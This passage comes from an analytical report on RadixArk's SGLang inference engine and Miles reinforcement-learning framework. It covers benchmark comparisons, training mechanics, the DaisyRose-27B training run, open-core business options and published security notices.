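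The GB300's gain over its immediate predecessor, the GB200, is smaller. With prompts of 128,000 tokens and answers of 8,000, LMSYS measured 226 output tokens a second per chip on the GB300 and 148 on the GB200, a ratio of 1.53. Most of this gain probably came from the GB300's 50% more memory, which leaves room for the caches of about 40 such requests per chip instead of 24. Speculative decoding then raised each user's speed from 23 to 43 tokens a second without changing total throughput, as one would expect when memory is the limit and arithmetic units are idle.

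### Is SGLang the fastest open engine?

RadixArk calls SGLang the "fastest" open engine. When DeepSeek-V4 came out, LMSYS published one direct comparison, and SGLang decoded faster than an unnamed open-source rival on a 30,000-token prompt. But on the larger model, speculative decoding produced about 2.5 tokens per check for SGLang and about 1.2 for the rival. This alone could account for a twofold difference in speed, and LMSYS suspected that the rival's speculative decoding was not working properly. LMSYS describes the result as a snapshot, "not a definitive ranking".

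Independent tests are more useful. The largest are SemiAnalysis' InferenceX reports, and engineers from the main projects help tune their own entries. Two papers report exact figures from smaller experiments. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran several models with SGLang, vLLM and a third engine, LMDeploy, on school math problems. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) compared vLLM with TensorRT-LLM but left out SGLang.

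| Test | Model and chip | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, February | DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, NVIDIA B200 | Random text, no prefix reuse, separate prefill machines | TensorRT-LLM ahead of SGLang |
| *The Silent Hyperparameter*, May | One of several models | School mathematics problems | SGLang 148 tokens a second, vLLM 140; first token after 0.019 and 0.015 seconds |
| Shan and colleagues, June | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, NVIDIA B200 | InferenceX | TensorRT-LLM ahead with large batches, behind at high speeds per user |
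| Quilici and colleagues, August | Qwen3.5-397B, NVIDIA chips | Recorded coding-agent sessions | Much shorter wait for the first token with SGLang than with TensorRT-LLM |
| Quilici and colleagues, August | MiniMax M3, NVIDIA B300 | Recorded coding-agent sessions | TensorRT-LLM best for its cost; vLLM close, and better when the first token must come quickly |
| *Inference Validation for Regulated AI*, November | Qwen3-8B at 8 bits, NVIDIA L40S | 12 combinations of prompt and answer length | TensorRT-LLM 35% ahead of vLLM with one request at a time, vLLM 19% ahead with 100 |

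These results don't support the claim that SGLang is the fastest in general. TensorRT-LLM, whose code is also public, often beats it on NVIDIA's chips. RadixArk could reply that TensorRT-LLM runs only on those chips and was slow to support DeepSeek-V4, which leaves vLLM as the main rival. The evidence that SGLang is faster than vLLM is mixed. In the August tests of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, AMD's own engine on AMD chips finished its answers sooner than vLLM on the B200 but not sooner than SGLang on the B200, which suggests that SGLang was faster than vLLM. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, SGLang's throughput was about 5% higher than vLLM's in one case and 2% higher in another, but vLLM produced the first token sooner in both.

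Such small leads can disappear with the next release. On 21 August, days before the AgentX report came out, improvements to vLLM moved NVIDIA's B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X in performance per dollar on DeepSeek-V4 Pro. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that many published wins compare a carefully tuned engine with a rival at its default settings, and that tuning both can change the order.

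The ranking also depends on what each engine does well. An efficient scheduler helps most when there are many requests, and fast kernels help most when there are few. Good prefix caching helps with agents, but not in a test that switches it off, as InferenceX did in February. With speculative decoding, performance also depends on how the engine runs the draft model. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) found TensorRT-LLM faster than vLLM on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, largely because TensorRT-LLM runs the draft and main models as one program, while vLLM has to pass data between two programs.

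Even the wording of the test prompts can affect the result. Many benchmarks use random tokens, on the assumption that only length matters. Pan and colleagues compared random text with real agent sessions of the same length on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. With random text, the 32 busiest experts in each layer handled 78% of the prefill work, but the same experts handled 14% with the real text. Random text can therefore overload a few chips in a way that real traffic would not, making an engine that relies on expert parallelism look slower than it is.

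## How Miles trains models by reinforcement learning

Miles connects SGLang to a training program so that a model can learn from its own attempts at a task. SGLang generates the attempts, and Miles collects the scores, adjusts the model and sends the new version back to SGLang. Miles also has the difficult task of keeping the two programs consistent on which tokens the model wrote and how likely each one was.

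### From slime to version 0.1

RadixArk based Miles on an existing project called slime. The package page, *Miles*, calls it a fork, meaning that its developers copied slime's code and developed it separately. Slime comes from the team behind GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *GLM-5* page, the team developed slime because reinforcement learning on large models was too inefficient. When Miles came out in November 2025, LMSYS's *Introducing Miles* (2025) presented it as a version for companies that train large mixture-of-experts models on new chips. Most of the additions had also gone back into slime.

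The package page credits Miles's launch to InfiXAI, Ant Group, SGLang's reinforcement learning team and the Miles community. RadixArk now leads the project, but it has a smaller head start over other users of slime than its founders had with SGLang. LMSYS invited developers to choose Miles or slime, whichever suited them.

Miles also relies heavily on existing software. As PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) explains, SGLang generates the attempts, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM trains the model, and a program called Ray starts and supervises the processes on all the machines. RadixArk's main contribution is making these parts work together at scale.

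LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) announced version 0.1 on 18 August. The release combined a mode that runs generation and training at the same time, faster ways of sending out the new model, training with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and tested set-ups for coding agents. Many of these features had already come out separately during the year. A longer technical report, also called *Miles v0.1* (Chen, Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), followed in September and describes more carefully what the software can't yet do.

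### One training cycle

Chen and colleagues describe a run on GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. They used 64 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, half for generating rollouts and half for training. Each training batch had 64 rollouts, with eight attempts at each of eight tasks.

Every task was a coding problem that the model had to solve by typing commands. For each attempt, Miles opened a sandbox, a disposable copy of a computer system where the model could run programs and edit files without affecting anything else. SGLang generated a command, the sandbox ran it, and the output became part of the prompt for the next command. An attempt could last at most 30 turns or an hour, and then the task's test script graded the result.

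A raw score doesn't tell the trainer much, because some tasks are easier than others. Miles therefore offers a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares attempts at the same task:

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

If two of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. The two successes then have an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures have an advantage of −0.25. GRPO often also divides these advantages by how much the scores vary. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

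If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Miles lets users discard such groups, but only after the chips have spent time generating them. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, compared with about 6% if it solves the task 30% of the time. Task difficulty therefore strongly affects how much the model learns from a given amount of computing.

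Training needs much more memory than generating. Besides the model itself, the trainer keeps a high-precision copy of every parameter and two running averages of past adjustments, which together take 12 bytes per parameter. For GLM-5.2 on 32 training chips, that is:

744 billion × 12 bytes ÷ 32 = 279 GB per chip

That would leave almost no room for anything else in a GB300's 288 gigabytes of memory. Miles keeps this data on disk and loads it one piece at a time during each update.

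The new parameters then have to reach every machine that generates text. The default method broadcasts a full copy, which took 53 seconds for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on a large cluster of H100 chips. Version 0.1 can instead send each chip only the part it needs, directly from several training chips at once, which took 7 seconds. On a single server, though, the direct method was up to 70% slower than broadcasting. Miles can also send only the bytes that have changed. A training step usually changes only about 2% of the parameters when SGLang stores them at 16 bits, so in LMSYS's test with the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, this cut each update from 62.4 gigabytes to less than 1.

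Miles can also run the cycle without a grader. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token the student wrote by how likely the teacher would have been to choose it. LMSYS reported in August that this cut the average length of a model's answers from 18,600 tokens to about 6,000 and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 84.6% to 89.5%. The September report describes a run with smaller improvements, in which length fell from 14,070 to 6,132 tokens and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.2%. That accuracy gain is within the margin of error, and Chen and colleagues claim only that the answers became shorter.

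### Waiting for the slowest attempt

The simplest schedule alternates generation and training. SGLang generates a whole batch, the trainer updates the model, and SGLang starts again with the new parameters. Every attempt in the batch comes from the current model, but one slow attempt holds up everything else.

Suppose 64 attempts run at once. They take 6 minutes on average, the slowest takes 20, and the training step takes 5. If generation and training take turns, each batch takes 25 minutes, and most of the generating chips are idle for much of that time.

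In Miles's fully asynchronous mode, SGLang starts new attempts as old ones finish, and the trainer takes completed groups from a queue. In the example, 64 attempts finish about every 6 minutes on average, so the trainer can process a batch about that often instead of every 25 minutes. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because the asynchronous mode needs separate chips for generating and training, while the two can share chips when they take turns.

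Operators can also use the queue to decide how to divide the chips between generation and training. If the queue is always empty, generation is too slow and needs more chips. If it is always full, the trainer is the bottleneck, and finished attempts get older while they wait.

Age matters because the model has changed since it wrote them. Miles measures the staleness of a group of attempts as:

staleness = trainer's current version − oldest version that wrote any part of the group

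A group's staleness is the number of model versions between its oldest tokens and the trainer. If the oldest tokens come from version 10 and the trainer has reached version 13, the staleness is 3. A single attempt can contain text from several versions because Miles normally interrupts requests when new parameters arrive, then continues them with the updated model. Operators set a staleness limit, and Miles drops any group that exceeds it, either discarding the task or retrying it later.

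In the GLM-5.2 run, the parameters used for generation were on average 1.7 steps behind the trainer's, according to LMSYS. The median step took 263 seconds over the first 30 measured steps. Miles allowed 128 attempts at a time, but SGLang was generating text for only about 90 to 100 of them because the others were waiting for a command to finish. The average score rose from 0.438 to 0.556 over 100 steps. Chen and colleagues don't count this as a proven improvement, because a single run can't rule out chance. They also didn't repeat the run with generation and training taking turns, so the results show that the asynchronous mode works on a very large model but don't measure how much time it saves.

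### When SGLang and the trainer disagree

SGLang and the trainer give the same token slightly different probabilities partly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. SGLang and the trainer use different kernels, group requests differently and often store numbers at different precision, so they round differently billions of times.

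The two programs can also have different tokens for the same output. An agent's output is usually converted to ordinary text before the next turn, and converting that text back into tokens may split a word differently. The trainer would then learn from a sequence the model never wrote. Miles avoids this by storing the original tokens and converting only the text added since, but this depends on its settings. In the loosest setting, Miles treats two messages as the same if their visible text matches, so the trainer may get a record of a command the agent never gave.

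The importance ratio measures the remaining disagreement for each token:

importance ratio = trainer's probability for the token ÷ SGLang's probability when it generated the token

A ratio of 1 means SGLang and the trainer agree. If SGLang chose a token 2% of the time but the trainer's version of the model would choose it 5% of the time, the token appears too rarely in the data. The trainer can correct for this by counting each appearance 2.5 times. But a few tokens with very high ratios could then dominate the update. Miles offers two ways to limit the ratios, shown here for a two-token answer with the default limit of 2.

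| Token | SGLang's probability | Trainer's probability | Importance ratio | Weight if Miles caps high ratios | Weight if Miles drops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

Both methods make training more stable by giving up some accuracy in the correction, so it is better to start with ratios close to 1. Stale attempts also move the ratio away from 1, and better arithmetic can't fix that because the parameters have changed.

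Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. A tiny rounding difference can, for example, lead the router to pick experts 2 and 8 during training when it picked 2 and 7 during generation. The trainer then adjusts expert 8, which had no part in choosing the token, and leaves expert 7 unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which such errors built up until training collapsed.

Miles can prevent this with rollout routing replay. SGLang records which experts it used for every token in every layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. For a model with 60 layers that picks eight experts per token, the record of a 32,000-token attempt takes about 60 megabytes. Replay is optional, and the GLM-5.2 run didn't use it. Chen and colleagues note that it may help little in asynchronous training, which has many other sources of mismatch.

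The strictest solution is to make both programs do the same arithmetic in the same order. Miles can then reduce the difference between the two probabilities to zero. But as of September this worked only for two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and it slowed generation. For larger models, developers have to accept a close match.

### The Inkling example

Closely matching the training calculations to SGLang's took a lot of work for Inkling, the 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. Inkling's layers include a short convolution, which mixes each token's data with that of the three tokens before it. The Miles developers wrote a training kernel that does this calculation at 32-bit precision and adds the results in the same order as SGLang. They matched the arithmetic inside the experts in a similar way.

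Inkling's router picks the experts and sets the weight each one gets. Miles also replays SGLang's picks but recalculates the weights, so the router can still learn how much to rely on each expert.

LMSYS tested this by training all of Inkling's parameters on mathematics problems with 48 GB300 chips. The KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities (a measure of their average gap, which is zero if they are identical) stayed around 0.001. It averaged 0.037 in the GLM-5.2 run, which used older attempts, no replay, and 8-bit numbers for generation but 16-bit numbers for training. All of these probably widened the gap, and the two figures may also come from different formulas. Inkling's scores rose steadily both in training and on a separate mathematics test. This is good evidence that Miles could train a new and unusual design soon after its release, but LMSYS ran no version without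 matched kernels or replay, so the experiment doesn't show how much each helped.

The developers also trained Inkling with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Miles then only had to send those parameters to SGLang, which cut each transfer from 49.4 seconds to 2.5. The training step was only 15% shorter.

For some models, day-0 support for training covers only LoRA. According to Chen and colleagues, the release-day set-ups for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 could not train all the parameters because models of that size would not have fit on the cluster. In September, the code for both had not yet been merged into the main version of Miles.

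### Can a trillion-parameter model fit on one card?

On the day of RadixArk's launch, SiliconANGLE wrote that Miles can compress a model with a trillion parameters so that it fits in the memory of a single high-end graphics card. This is almost certainly wrong. The smallest format in Miles's published training methods uses 4 bits per parameter:

1 trillion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 GB

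NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least four of them. Fitting it on one would require storing each parameter in about 1.1 bits, with no space left for the KV cache.

The mistake probably comes from the developers. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) makes the same claim in its title and list of benefits. But its results describe a model of about one terabyte running on a single machine, and a standard server has eight H200s with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Before compression, the model needed two machines, and the connection between them slowed generation. Fitting it on one server is an improvement, though a much smaller one than fitting it on one H200.

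The compression also applies only to the copy that SGLang uses to generate text. The trainer still stores the parameters at 16 bits, but rounds them to 4-bit values whenever it runs the model, so that the model learns to tolerate the rounding. In LMSYS's tests, the gap between the two programs grew when only one of them rounded. The rounding made training "noticeably slower", which cancels part of the saving from faster generation. The evidence therefore only partly supports SiliconANGLE's further statement that compression significantly reduces training costs.

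### The DaisyRose run

RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B*, published on 18 November 2026, is the most detailed account of Miles in use over several weeks. It describes the company's first model, DaisyRose-27B, which RadixArk made by training Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on about 1,200 tasks for 18 days. The run used 144 H200 chips, 128 to generate attempts and 16 to train. It took 63,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $250,000 at $4 per chip-hour, excluding the sandboxes, staff and any earlier experiments.

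RadixArk and a partner, Eigent AI, built thousands of candidate tasks and kept those that exposed mistakes the original model made. They adjusted each task until the model solved it neither too often nor too rarely, which avoids the wasted groups described earlier. They also reviewed the model's attempts and fixed or removed any task it could pass without solving. Each attempt could take up to an hour and a half and involve more than 100 uses of tools.

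The table gives the scores before and after training. For Terminal-Bench 4.1, a difficult test of long command-line tasks, RadixArk reports pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt. This is stricter than counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | DaisyRose-27B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 6.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 4.0 |
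| SWE-Bench Pro v2 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 3.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.5 | 82.4 | 2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.2 | 90.7 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 33.9 | 34.3 | 0.4 |

The score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, one of the tests most similar to the training tasks, more than doubled, although the model still fails 88% of the time. The smallest gains could easily be due to chance, since GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and its 1.5-point gain amounts to about three of them. Still, none of the seven scores fell, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged the model's other skills.

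The scores reflect the tasks and the training method more than Miles. Another framework might have produced a similar model from the same 1,200 tasks. The software mainly affects how long training takes and whether a run of several weeks stays stable. RadixArk reports that speed and efficiency held steady throughout.

However, for this run RadixArk used an internal trainer that it has not released, together with Miles's asynchronous mode. It compared this trainer with the open one that comes with Miles, which is based on Megatron-LM.

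| Measure | Internal trainer | Open trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips' peak arithmetic used for training, Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 16% |
| Tokens per second during a training step | 19,300 | 13,500 |
| Tokens per second over the whole run, including waiting | 16,800 | 8,300 |
| Share of peak arithmetic, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.1% | 2.6% |
| Share of peak arithmetic, GLM-5.3-Flash | 11.7% | less than 1% |

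At 8,300 tokens a second, the DaisyRose run would have taken about 36 days instead of 18. RadixArk calculates from the 37% and 16% figures that its own trainer needs 57% less chip time for the same training. But during a training step, that trainer processed only 43% more tokens per second, which would mean a saving of 30%. The gap may exist because the two trainers worked on sessions of different lengths, since longer sessions need more arithmetic per token. RadixArk says the open trainer's results came from "comparable runs", which could still have differed in session length.

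Faster training steps accounted for only about half of the twofold gain in overall speed. The rest came from losing less time between steps. The internal trainer's overall speed was 87% of its speed during a step, compared with 61% for the open trainer.

The last two rows of the table matter more for users of the free software, because both models are mixtures of experts, the kind Miles was designed to train. On GLM-5.3-Flash, which has roughly 300 billion parameters, the open trainer used less than 1% of what the chips could do. RadixArk may not have tuned the open trainer as carefully as its own, but a gap of more than ten times is too large for tuning alone to explain. The gap also gives the company something to sell that users can't get by downloading Miles.

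## How RadixArk can earn money from free software

RadixArk gives away most of its software but does not release its fastest trainer. This business model is usually called open core. The main program is free, and customers pay for hosting, support or closed additions. The table shows what RadixArk gave away and what it held back as of December 2026. RadixArk could sell much of what is in the right-hand column, but is not known to do so.

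| Area | Free | Sold, or available to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | SGLang | Hosting of customers' models |
| Training models | Miles, with the open trainer | Hosted training, the faster internal trainer |
| Sandboxes for agents | AgentENV, an open project to which RadixArk contributes | RadixArk's own sandbox service |
| Models | DaisyRose-27B, at three levels of precision | Help with training a customer's own model |
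| Solving problems | Public bug reports and discussion | Support contracts |

According to PyTorch, the open version of Miles includes monitoring and fault recovery, which open-core companies often reserve for paying customers.

### The platform in December 2026

RadixArk runs a hosted service, which it calls its platform, with a log-in page on its website. API Evangelist, an independent directory of software interfaces, describes the platform in its profile *RadixArk* as serving developers, enterprises and research labs. When the directory scored the company in September, RadixArk had no public API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests. Most hosted inference services depend on one, so the platform was probably still at an early stage or open mainly to selected customers. In its AI Infra Summit exhibitor listing, *RadixArk*, the company nevertheless says in the present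 tense that "we ship managed infrastructure and tooling".

RadixArk's prices are not public. Its website menu has no link to a pricing page, and the company named no paying customers in its launch release or its account of DaisyRose.

In its launch release, RadixArk describes its intended product as a single platform where customers train their own models, fine-tune open ones, run reinforcement learning and serve the results, while keeping ownership of their models. The company contrasts the platform with services that mainly sell access to ready-made models.

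### Renting out chips with software on top

RadixArk could rent chips from a cloud company, run customers' models on them and charge more than the rent. The customers would be companies that want an open or custom model but don't want to manage servers. The cloud company Akamai plans to charge for its own service in the two usual ways: per token on shared chips, or per hour for chips reserved for one customer. With hourly pricing, the customer pays for idle time. With token pricing, the provider does, so its profit depends on how much of its capacity it sells:

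share of capacity needed to cover the rent = hourly rent ÷ (price per million tokens × millions of tokens per hour at full load)

Suppose a provider rents a chip for $3 an hour, can produce 9 million tokens an hour on it at full load, and charges $0.60 per million. The provider has to sell 56% of that capacity to pay the rent. The table shows what happens if the engine becomes 20% faster or the price falls.

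| Case | Price per million tokens | Tokens per hour at full load | Capacity needed to cover rent | Revenue left after rent, with 80% sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.60 | 9 million | 56% | 31% |
| Only RadixArk has the faster engine | $0.60 | 10.8 million | 46% | 42% |
| Every provider has it, and competition lowers the price | $0.50 | 10.8 million | 56% | 31% |
| The price falls without a faster engine | $0.50 | 9 million | 67% | 17% |

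RadixArk gains a lot from a faster engine that nobody else has. But when it publishes an improvement to SGLang, its rivals get it too, and competition can force them all to pass the whole saving on to customers. RadixArk also has to pay for engineers, networking and sales out of the revenue left after rent.

Revenue per token is already falling in parts of this market. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers, earned about 60% less per token by July 2026 than in March. Chinese open models grew to more than half of its usage over that period, so the drop mostly reflects a switch to cheaper models rather than price cuts on the same ones. Palazzolo calls the market "very crowded" in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*.

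RadixArk would also compete with the companies that rent it chips. ScitiX (2026) says RadixArk runs its heaviest workloads on ScitiX's platform, which ScitiX also sells to businesses that want to run open models. ScitiX owns its chips, so it doesn't pay another company's markup. Albergotti (2026), in *Crusoe launches cloud product to take on hyperscalers*, reports that specialised AI clouds such as Crusoe and CoreWeave are also adding services, because the margins are much higher than on data centres alone. He also sees an opening for newcomers, because startups with customised models need to optimise them but don't want to spend time on it, which is close to RadixArk's case for its platform.

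Hosted training may leave more room for profit, since fewer companies know how to do it. But here too RadixArk faces a company that uses SGLang, Thinking Machines Lab. That company offered its hosted training service, Tinker, free at first, planning to charge by usage later. It also publishes a free library of training methods that run on Tinker, which brings customers to the paid service.

### Support contracts

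A company that runs SGLang on its own chips could pay RadixArk to answer urgent questions, fix faults and tune the engine for its models. This work would require engineers but few chips. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year and can look after five customers who each pay $160,000 a year, RadixArk would have half the revenue left after paying the engineer. To double its revenue, RadixArk would have to hire about twice as many engineers, who would otherwise be improving the software.

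The state of SGLang 1.0, released on 4 December 2026, suggests that some companies would pay for maintenance. According to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a summary from the Korean PyTorch community, the project had until then put speed of development ahead of stability and often renamed settings. From 1.0 onwards, it promises to warn users at least one release before removing a documented setting. It also promises that the software will reject settings it can't follow instead of silently changing them, although version 1.0 still made silent changes in five known cases. The project had not yet published a policy on which features are stable or how long it will keep old ones. A bank that wants to run one version for three years could reasonably pay someone to maintain it.

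Companies that use SGLang can get support from sources other than RadixArk. NVIDIA updates its own package of the engine every month and publishes the results of security scans, according to its *SGLang Release Notes*. The largest users also have engineers who know the code well. RadixArk's best customers for support are probably companies big enough to run their own models but too small to employ such engineers, and they will need less help as the free version becomes more stable.

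### Closed additions

Closed software has the best margin because, once it is written, selling it to another customer costs almost nothing. RadixArk could sell its internal trainer to companies that train models often, either as software or as part of hosted training. A customer should pay no more than the trainer saves in chip rent. For the DaisyRose run, the open trainer would have needed about 63,000 more chip-hours. At an illustrative $3 an hour, the limit for a run of this size is about $190,000, and it falls whenever someone improves the open trainer.

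RadixArk could also charge for its sandbox service. Between mid-September and mid-November, the service ran about 944,000 sandboxes for the DaisyRose project, with up to 1,566 open at once. RadixArk says its infrastructure cost was about 80% less than popular sandbox providers would have charged, partly because each sandbox gets only the memory it uses. This compares RadixArk's cost with other companies' prices, which also have to cover staff and profit. If a provider charges $100 for work that costs RadixArk $20 in infrastructure, RadixArk could charge $50 and have $30 left for everything else. The service grew from one machine to 12 during the project, so the evidence comes from a fairly small operation with one demanding customer, RadixArk itself.

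Other additions could make SGLang easier to operate. Version 1.0 of sgl-router, the new free program that distributes requests among servers, can't encrypt connections, limit how many requests a user sends, check customers' keys or serve several models. Businesses need all of these features, so RadixArk could sell them. But free alternatives exist for much of this software. llm-d (2026), a project founded by Red Hat, IBM, Google Cloud, CoreWeave and NVIDIA, released version 1.0 in October. It works with SGLang and vLLM, shares capacity fairly among groups of users, and keeps the service running during upgrades. RadixArk can therefore charge a lot only for additions that are hard to copy, such as a fast trainer.

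### Cloud companies can sell SGLang too

The biggest difficulty for all of these plans is that the Apache 2.0 licence lets any cloud company build a paid service on SGLang without paying RadixArk. Atlas Cloud (2025) launched one in May 2025, before Sheng had left xAI, and developed it with the SGLang project. Clarifai, another AI platform, offers SGLang as a way to run models, according to its documentation page *SGLang*. SGLang's own list of users includes the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle clouds. LMSYS lists some smaller clouds, Atlas Cloud, Voltage Park and Novita AI, as donors, but their donations go to the nonprofit and don't add to RadixArk's revenue.

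Atlas Cloud says hardware is up to 80% of the cost of operating AI. At 80%, a provider that gets its chips 20% cheaper cuts its total costs by 16%. The large clouds can often get such discounts and RadixArk can't, so its software needs to save at least as much.

Databricks, which investors valued at more than $100 billion in September 2025, is the most encouraging precedent. Stoica and other Berkeley researchers founded it in 2013 around Apache Spark, a free program for processing large amounts of data. Spark has the same licence as SGLang and also belongs to a nonprofit, the Apache Software Foundation. Amazon and Google sell hosted versions of Spark, but Databricks still built its business from its own hosted platform. It later added Photon, a closed engine that runs many Spark jobs faster. RadixArk's division between an open trainer and a faster closed one looks much the same.

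Customers find it hard to leave Databricks because they build up years of data and jobs there. Moving an open model to another host is easier. Akamai and many others accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer may only need to change the API address and key. Hosted training would be harder to leave, since customers would have to move their tasks, sandboxes and scoring programs.

Elastic and Redis changed their licences to try to stop cloud companies from selling their software. Amazon was selling Elastic's search program, Elasticsearch, as a hosted service. In 2021, Elastic introduced terms that made this much harder, and Amazon responded by developing the last free version as OpenSearch. Elastic's annual revenue still grew from about $600 million to almost $1.5 billion over the next four years, and the company added an open-source licence again in 2024. Redis, whose database many websites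 use to store data they need quickly, made a similar change in March 2024. Within days, the Linux Foundation launched a free successor, Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis added an open-source licence the following year. Both companies survived, but the changes gave cloud companies a reason to fund a permanent competitor to each.

RadixArk has even less to gain from this approach because it doesn't control SGLang. In November 2026, LMSYS launched a consortium to help shape the project's plans. NewsBreak's *LMSYS Org Forms SGLang Consortium with NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Meta* (2026) lists RadixArk as a founding member, along with Intel, Cloudflare, Modal and the four companies in the title. If RadixArk put its own improvements under a restrictive licence, the other members could continue with the free version.

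RadixArk's supporters can reply that maintainers know the code best and see new models first. Knowing the code is an advantage when a customer has an unusual model or a fault that nobody else can find. Early access to models is worth less, because once the maintainers publish support for a new model, every cloud company can use it the same day. RadixArk could withhold the code for a few weeks, but model developers want as many hosts as possible to run their models at release, and they would have less reason to share designs with a company that withheld it.

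### When the best version stays closed

The closed trainer is in tension with the statement by Zhou and Fang that supporting the free projects is RadixArk's "primary goal". RadixArk can give customers more reason to pay by withholding improvements that would make Miles better for everyone. The DaisyRose announcement invites readers to train their own agents with the free software, which does not include the trainer that made the model. Outside contributors may also be less willing to work on the open trainer without pay if RadixArk keeps a much faster one for itself.

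There is a good case for some closed software. RadixArk has to earn money to keep paying people to maintain the free projects, and nobody is worse off because it built a second trainer. It may also release that trainer later. Databricks first sold its storage software, Delta, as a closed product, then opened its core in 2019. So far, RadixArk seems to treat SGLang differently from Miles, since its work with Intel and Google goes into SGLang's public version. If the open trainer doesn't get better at mixture-of-experts models, where it is furthest behind, the free version of Miles will increasingly be a trial of the paid one.

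### Who fixes security flaws

Much of the work of maintaining free software earns no money directly, and security work is the most serious example. Between March and July 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published four notices covering 13 flaws in SGLang.

| Notice | Flaws | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 3 | Fixed in version 0.5.10, by 7 April |
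| 18 May | 3 | No reply to CERT/CC and no patch when the notice came out |
| 16 July | 1 | No reply and no patch when the notice came out |
| 30 July | 6 | Attempts at coordination failed, and no patch when the notice came out |

Many of the flaws involve pickle, a Python format that stores data together with instructions for rebuilding it. A program that loads a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's commands. Operators can greatly reduce the risk by keeping SGLang off untrusted networks. Several flaws affect only servers with optional features turned on, but some of those from 30 July apply more broadly. CERT/CC warned that an attacker could steal a model's parameters from a server that had no access keys set, and that a server with only an administrator's key could reveal its keys to outsiders.

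CERT/CC published its May notice, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), 13 days after RadixArk announced its $100 million. CERT/CC had notified the project on 2 April, so the maintainers had more than six weeks to reply. By July they had at least begun to replace pickle, the underlying cause, with a safer format, though pickle was still the default. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the notices, reports this in CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026).

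Version 1.0 requires an administrator's key for sensitive functions such as replacing a model's parameters, which probably blocks some of the attacks from July. But according to PyTorchKR, the release left out two security fixes that the developers had added to the code in progress. One adds access keys to the server for image-generating models. The other stops users from making SGLang fetch files from private network addresses, a weakness similar to another of the flaws from 30 July.

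Nobody is legally required to fix any of this. The standard Apache notice, which appears in NVIDIA's *Source code for cloudai.workloads.sglang.sglang* (2026), offers software "AS IS", without warranties. The security notices concern the SGLang project, not RadixArk, and the maintainers work for several companies. Still, RadixArk has promised to spend part of its money on SGLang and describes its platform's foundations as "battle-tested". A few engineers who answer security reports promptly would cost little compared with the damage a serious break-in could do to its business. RadixArk could include faster fixes in a support contract, but it would lose trust if it left free users exposed.

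### What $100 million can pay for

At $3 an hour, the chips for the DaisyRose run cost about $190,000, so RadixArk could repeat the run more than 500 times with its seed money. Salaries and a hosted service cost far more. *E2E Networks Launches Blaze AI Inference Service* (Hart, 2026) gives an example of a new service's scale. The Indian cloud company E2E Networks launched a pay-per-token service in November with 1,024 NVIDIA chips. The table's figures are based on the same hourly chip price and an assumed staff of 50 who cost $400,000 each, since RadixArk's payroll is not public.

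| Expense | Cost per year | How long $100 million would last |
|---|---|---|
| 50 employees | $20 million | 5 years |
| 1,024 chips | $27 million | 3 years and 9 months |
| 50 employees and 1,024 chips | $47 million | 2 years and 2 months |
| 10,000 chips | $263 million | Less than 5 months |

RadixArk can therefore afford a strong engineering team for years, and a modest hosted service for about two years without customers. A service with 10,000 chips would need customers to cover most of the rent almost from the start. RadixArk could reduce the risk by renting chips only after a customer has signed up and charging by the hour, but that would rule out the cheap pay-per-token service that attracts individual developers.

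## How RadixArk's price compares with its rivals'

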